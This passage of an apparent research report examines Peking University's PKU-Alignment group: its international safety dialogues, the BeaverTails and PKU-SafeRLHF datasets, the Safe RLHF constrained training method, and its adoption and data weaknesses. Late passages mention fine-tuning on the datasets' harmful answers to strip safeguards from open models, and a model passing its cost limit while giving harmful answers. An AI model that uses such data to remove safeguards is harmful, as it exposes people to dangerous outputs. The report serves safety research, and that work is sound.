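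Yang has remained active in at least one other international forum, the World Internet Conference. In July 2025 its *Leads of AI Safety and Governance Promotion Program* (2025) listed Yang alongside Qiao Yu of Shanghai AI Lab and Jimena Viveros, a member of the United Nations' advisory body on AI.

Other Chinese researchers have more formal arrangements. AIR Net (2025) is an international research network on AI development and governance, and Zeng Yi chaired its inauguration with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. A network gives people a reason to keep meeting after a conference ends, though it does not guarantee joint research.

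### Arguments over closer exchange

The main argument for exchange is that safety research helps everyone. Song and colleagues compare it to aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete on aircraft but share safety information. Bengio and colleagues argue that the parties can agree on priorities and share much of what researchers learn with little or no loss of competitiveness.

The argument is particularly strong for research on values. The alignment survey suggests a shared international data centre for values, but notes that someone must first decide which civilisations to include. In *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus* (2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues had language models negotiate guidelines across cultures. Each model proposed and revised guidelines, balancing consistency with its own position against acceptance by the others. Training on these negotiations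 cut a measure of cultural distance by up to 95.53%. The team also ran large studies with human participants. Foreign partners could help check whether the people a model is supposed to represent would accept the result.

Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares IDAIS to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met and helped prepare the ground for nuclear arms treaties. Noema's publisher, the Berggruen Institute, co-hosted the Venice meeting, so the magazine has an interest in the comparison. IDAIS has not produced a treaty, but participants presented the Beijing and Shanghai statements to senior Chinese officials. According to the organisers, officials responded with enthusiasm in Beijing.

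One objection is that too few exchanges focus on frontier safety or involve academic scientists. *The State of AI Safety in China* counted eight dialogues on AI between China and Western countries from 2022 to May 2024, only two of which focused on frontier safety. Most participants were experts in foreign policy or the military, and few were academic scientists. There have been more opportunities since then, including three further IDAIS meetings and two in Singapore, but Yang appears on only one of the four participant lists available for those five meetings.

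Others worry that exchange could help a rival. *International AI safety dialogues*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, weighs the risks and benefits of such meetings, and Bengio and colleagues make an exception for sensitive intellectual property. Alignment training can make a model more useful as well as safer, and Yang has led alignment work on Baichuan2, a Chinese company's model. However, the group already publishes much of its data and code, so a foreign co-author gives away little by discussing the same methods. The concern is more serious when a Western partner would share unpublished training techniques or details of dangerous capabilities.

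Politics could still hinder harmless projects. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes growing geopolitical tensions and substantial domestic challenges for CnAISDA. However, *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that President Trump said in November 2026 that he and Xi Jinping had agreed to pursue "joint guardrails" for AI. China's record of their meeting adds little detail, so it is too early to say whether this will make academic work easier. It is also unclear whether funding rules or research-security checks have ever stopped a project with Yang's group.

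## Who uses the group's datasets and tools

Among PKU-Alignment's releases, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF have the clearest record of outside use. Both are collections of questions and answers with safety labels. Other teams have trained models on them, extended them and added them to research databases. There is much less evidence that the group's data or methods have influenced a commercial product.

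The influence of a dataset or tool can be ranked roughly in six steps: the group releases it, people download it, papers cite it, researchers test models with it, they train models on it, and a developer puts the result into a product. Later steps are usually better evidence of influence, because a citation may be one of a hundred in a paper, while training data changes how a model behaves. But a widely used test can matter more than a training run that nobody builds on.

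### How the team built the datasets

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) built the first dataset, described in *BeaverTails*, from questions people wrote to provoke harmful answers, including a set published by the American company Anthropic. They kept only the opening question of each conversation. Alpaca-7B, a small model based on Meta's first Llama, then wrote several answers to each question.

More than 70 crowdworkers labelled the results in two stages. They first checked each question-and-answer pair against 14 categories of harm, such as violence, privacy violation and self-harm, and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They judged the pair as a whole, so a dangerous question with a responsible answer could count as safe. They then ranked the answers to each question separately for helpfulness and harmlessness.

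A complete recipe for methamphetamine would rank high for helpfulness and low for harmlessness. If annotators give only one overall ranking, each has to decide how to weigh helpfulness against harm, and the data doesn't record how they did it. With separate rankings, a developer can set the balance later.

The larger version of BeaverTails has 333,963 labelled question-and-answer pairs, of which 99,734 are distinct, because several people often labelled the same pair. The pairs cover 16,851 distinct questions. The dataset also has 361,903 comparisons for each of the two rankings.

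Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) used language models to generate most of the questions in the second dataset, *PKU-SafeRLHF*. A 70-billion-parameter Alpaca model generated 63.6% of them, and an "uncensored" version of another open model, WizardLM, generated 14.0%. Three smaller Alpaca models, based on successive generations of Llama, generated the answers. The dataset has 44,600 questions, 265,000 question-and-answer pairs and 166,800 preference comparisons.

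PKU-SafeRLHF has 19 harm categories and three severity levels. Minor harm has short-lived effects on individuals, who can recover without outside help. Moderate harm usually breaks the law and requires intervention by professionals or the government. Severe harm does lasting damage to whole groups and takes national or international resources to repair. A developer could use these levels to block the worst answers and treat milder ones more leniently.

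The team trained a safety filter on these labels. It distinguished safe from unsafe pairs with 93% accuracy, compared with 88% for Meta's Llama Guard 2. The test examples probably came from the same dataset, which would favour the team's filter because it was trained on that dataset's definition of harm. The filter was less accurate at classifying severity, and assigned only 64% of the severe cases to the right level.

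Both datasets have a CC BY-NC 4.0 licence, which lets people share and adapt them for non-commercial purposes if they give credit. This suits academic users but makes it harder for companies to adopt the data openly.

### Safe RLHF

The group's best-known training method uses the two sets of labels separately. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained a reward model to score helpfulness and a cost model to score harm. A cost above zero means that an answer is harmful, and a cost below zero means that it is safe. The goal is to

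maximise E[R] subject to E[C] + d ≤ 0

where R is the reward, C is the cost, E is the average over the model's answers and d is a safety margin. The team set d to 0 in the first round of training and to 3 in the next two, which meant that the average cost had to be −3 or lower.

To enforce the limit, the training program gives each answer a combined score of R − λC, where λ (lambda) is a penalty for harm. It also keeps a running average of the cost and updates the penalty by the rule

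ln λₖ₊₁ = ln λₖ + α · λₖ · (E[C] + d)

where k counts the updates and α sets how fast λ moves. While the model breaks the limit, the term in brackets is positive and λ rises. Once the model is safely within the limit, λ falls and helpfulness counts for more.

Suppose answer A has a reward of 2 and a cost of −1, while answer B has a reward of 5 and a cost of 2. Their combined scores are 2 + λ and 5 − 2λ. B scores higher when λ is 0.5, by 4 to 2.5, but A scores higher when λ is 2, by 4 to 1. The scores are equal when λ is 1. If a model keeps giving answers like B, λ will rise until training favours answers like A.

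The limit applies to the average cost, not to each answer. A model that gave answer A twice for every B would have an average cost of zero and meet the limit when d is 0, even though a third of its answers would be harmful. Dai and colleagues would have preferred to limit every answer but found this hard to do with reinforcement learning. The safety margin is a partial remedy.

The team applied the method to Alpaca-7B in three rounds and wrote new attack questions for the second and third. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. In human comparisons, the final model gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. These gains imply that people would prefer its answers to the original's about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

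Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed penalties, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high values improved one quality at the expense of the other. Penalties of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the adjustable penalty.

It is less clear how much the separate labels helped. Pairs of crowdworkers agreed on 69.00% of helpfulness judgements and 66.53% of safety judgements, compared with 61.65% when they gave one overall preference. But in BeaverTails, agreement on the separate rankings was 62.39% for helpfulness and 60.91% for harmlessness, about the same as for the overall preference. Models trained on separate labels outperformed those trained on combined ones in the BeaverTails experiments, but the training algorithm also differed, so the labels may not account for all of the improvement.

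The drop in harmful answers is large, but the team measured it on its own questions, with a small model and no follow-up questions. The method also depends on the cost model's accuracy. In the first round, the cost model classified 95.62% of test answers correctly as safe or unsafe, but this fell to about 85% in the next two rounds. A language model can meet the limit while still giving harmful answers if the cost model misclassifies them as safe.

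Later papers have tried to give Safe RLHF a firmer mathematical basis. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) builds directly on the method but criticizes it for giving no formal guarantee that the trained model will meet the safety limit. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that earlier approaches had only experimental support, and presents two algorithms that provably converge on the best solution, need no separate reward model and allow conversations of any length.

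*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) deals with safety during training. Some algorithms learn by trying out slightly altered versions of a model and asking people to compare the results, and any of those versions could behave harmfully. The paper's method keeps all of them within safety limits with high probability. These papers show that other researchers build on Safe RLHF, which is stronger evidence of influence than a passing citation, but they don't show that developers use it.

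### Software and usage figures

The group's older software is for safe reinforcement learning in general. The OmniSafe framework gives researchers common infrastructure for building and comparing algorithms. Safety-Gymnasium is a benchmark of shared tasks for comparing these algorithms, and Safe-Policy-Optimization collects algorithms for the same purpose.

Two newer projects are for language and multimodal models. Developers can add Aligner, a small model that rewrites another model's answers, without retraining the larger model, which avoids the cost of RLHF. The group itself has since made a medical version, which is not outside adoption. Align-Anything, the group's framework for training multimodal models, includes 200,000 human preference examples and a set of tests. It can train models on written feedback as well as on choices between answers.

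The counts below come from PKU-Alignment's GitHub page, beam's profile *PKU-Alignment/align-anything* on a site that tracks AI tools, and PKU-Alignment's page for the *PKU-SafeRLHF* dataset on the sharing site Hugging Face.

| Release | Count | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Align-Anything | 4,700 stars, 504 forks | May 2026 |
| Safe RLHF code | 1,600 stars, 133 forks | July 2026 |
| OmniSafe | 1,100 stars, 159 forks | July 2026 |
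| Safety-Gymnasium | 571 stars, 81 forks | July 2026 |
| Safe-Policy-Optimization | 415 stars, 61 forks | July 2026 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF dataset | 6,570 downloads, 171 likes | March 2026 |

A GitHub star is a bookmark and a fork is an editable copy, so neither shows that anyone ran the code. Align-Anything has by far the most stars. When the site beam recorded that figure, nobody had changed the project's code for ten months, and beam classed it as "dying". People may still use it, but new models and software updates can quickly make a training framework obsolete.

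Download counts are even harder to interpret. An earlier snapshot of PKU-Alignment's Hugging Face page, probably from 2024, shows 157,000 downloads for PKU-SafeRLHF. The later figure is much lower, so it can't be a running total and probably covers a recent period, such as a month. The fall doesn't necessarily mean that the dataset lost most of its users, because one automated system that fetches the data repeatedly can produce thousands of downloads. Likes rose from 98 to 171 between the two snapshots.

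### Baichuan, Pengcheng and HKGAI

The strongest claim about products comes from Yang's Berggruen Institute profile, which credits Yang with a leading role in alignment and open-source work on three Chinese models: Baichuan 2, Pengcheng's 33-billion-parameter model and the model from the Hong Kong Generative AI Research and Development Center (HKGAI). The developers' reports support parts of this claim.

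The evidence is best for Baichuan 2. The model's technical report, *Baichuan 2* (2023), lists Borong Zhang and Ce Bian among its authors, and both names also appear on the group's dataset papers, so people from the group probably worked on the model. According to the report, ten experts guided 50 outside annotators, who produced 200,000 attack prompts. Baichuan then trained the model with direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning, using one reward model that combined helpfulness and harmlessness. This differs from Safe RLHF, which keeps the two separate. The group seems to have contributed people and expertise to a commercial model, but it is unclear whether its public datasets were used.

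HKGAI comes closest to public deployment. HKUST, which leads the centre, reports that the centre released its V1 model in early 2025 and that civil servants were piloting applications such as HKPilot and HKChat. But *HKGAI-V1* (Han, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists four authors, all at HKUST or the centre and none at Peking University. Sirui Han and Yike Guo provide an indirect link, as they also co-wrote the conference version of *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025). This makes Yang's involvement plausible, but it doesn't show which data or methods went into the model.

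The profile is the only evidence about Pengcheng's model. Yang may well have led the alignment work, but a biography is weak evidence that Pengcheng uses the group's tools.

### Use by other research teams

*Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) used 10,000 examples from the group's BeaverTails dataset to train models with different balances between helpfulness and harmlessness. For some experiments, it replaced the human preferences with scores from the group's own reward and cost models and treated those scores as ground truth. This gives a clean test of an algorithm, but it carries any mistakes in the group's models into the results.

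Other researchers deliberately train models on the dataset's harmful answers, as Huang, Chen and Dong did in their study of rebound. The dataset is convenient for this because more than half of its labels are "unsafe".

AIMS at Stanford University provides 39,994 items from the newer dataset, *PKU-SafeRLHF*, in a laboratory measurement collection. The items are safety ratings of answers from three Alpaca models. Researchers can use them to study how tests behave, though the ratings do not cover current models.

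*Data for* (2025), the public data for the Evol-Preference project, is an extended and revised version of BeaverTails. The recommended split in its instructions is 70% of the examples for supervised fine-tuning and the rest for direct preference optimisation.

New papers still cite both datasets. *PoEM* (2026), on predicting the results of reinforcement learning, cites PKU-SafeRLHF, and *Suan* (2026), on preference training for safety, cites BeaverTails. Both papers came out in September 2026, more than three years after BeaverTails, which is a long time for data of this kind to keep being cited. But a citation does not show that a paper used the data.

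It is therefore well established that researchers, including some outside China, use the group's datasets and tools. It is unclear whether any large Western developer has trained a released model on the data. The group announced in April 2024 that Meta had "recognized" BeaverTails, but that could mean much less than training on it. The licence gives companies a reason to collect their own data.

### Weaknesses of the data

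The BeaverTails labels contain a lot of noise. When annotators ranked answers, they agreed not much more often than the 50% expected from two people choosing between two answers at random. They agreed more often, 81.68% of the time, on the simpler task of judging whether a question-answer pair was safe. Some disagreement is unavoidable, since people differ about which of two bad answers is worse, but a model trained on these rankings will learn some preferences that are little more than chance.

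PKU-SafeRLHF was partly a response to such problems. Its annotators worked with AI assistance, which the team says made the labels more consistent, though consistent labels can still be wrong if annotators follow the AI's mistakes. The team also filtered the answers and reports 32% less garbled or unclear text than in BeaverTails. In direct comparisons, models trained on the newer data beat those trained on BeaverTails at least 80% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The team made these comparisons itself, but the margin is wide enough to suggest a real improvement.

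The newer dataset is also dated. Its answers come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the best of them based on Llama 3. The team chose small models so that other researchers could repeat the training on a single machine with eight graphics processors, but the mistakes of small models in 2024 may not resemble those of current systems. The data also covers little of the harm that builds up over a long conversation or that an agent causes by using software tools.

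The group has made less progress on cultural scope. In the BeaverTails paper, Ji and colleagues acknowledged that their annotators had similar backgrounds and said they planned to recruit through the international platforms Amazon MTurk and Upwork. For Safe RLHF, the team considered those platforms but chose a local company, which it could supervise more closely. PKU-SafeRLHF then relied on 28 full-time workers, apparently in Beijing, since the paper compares their pay with the city's minimum wage.

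This matters most for categories whose meaning varies by country. PKU-SafeRLHF includes "endangering national security" and "disrupting public order", and Chinese and European annotators might well apply those labels differently. Foreign teams can still use the data, but they should check a sample of these labels before training a model on them.

The group also acknowledges that publishing so many harmful answers carries a risk, since someone could use either dataset to train a malicious assistant. It condemns such use, but a licence won't stop a person who intends harm. The answers probably add little danger, because small and fairly weak models wrote them. The more serious concern is that people could use the data to strip the safeguards from open models, and the rebound experiments show how little data that can take. But researchers want the data for such experiments, because they need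 harmful examples to test whether safeguards hold.
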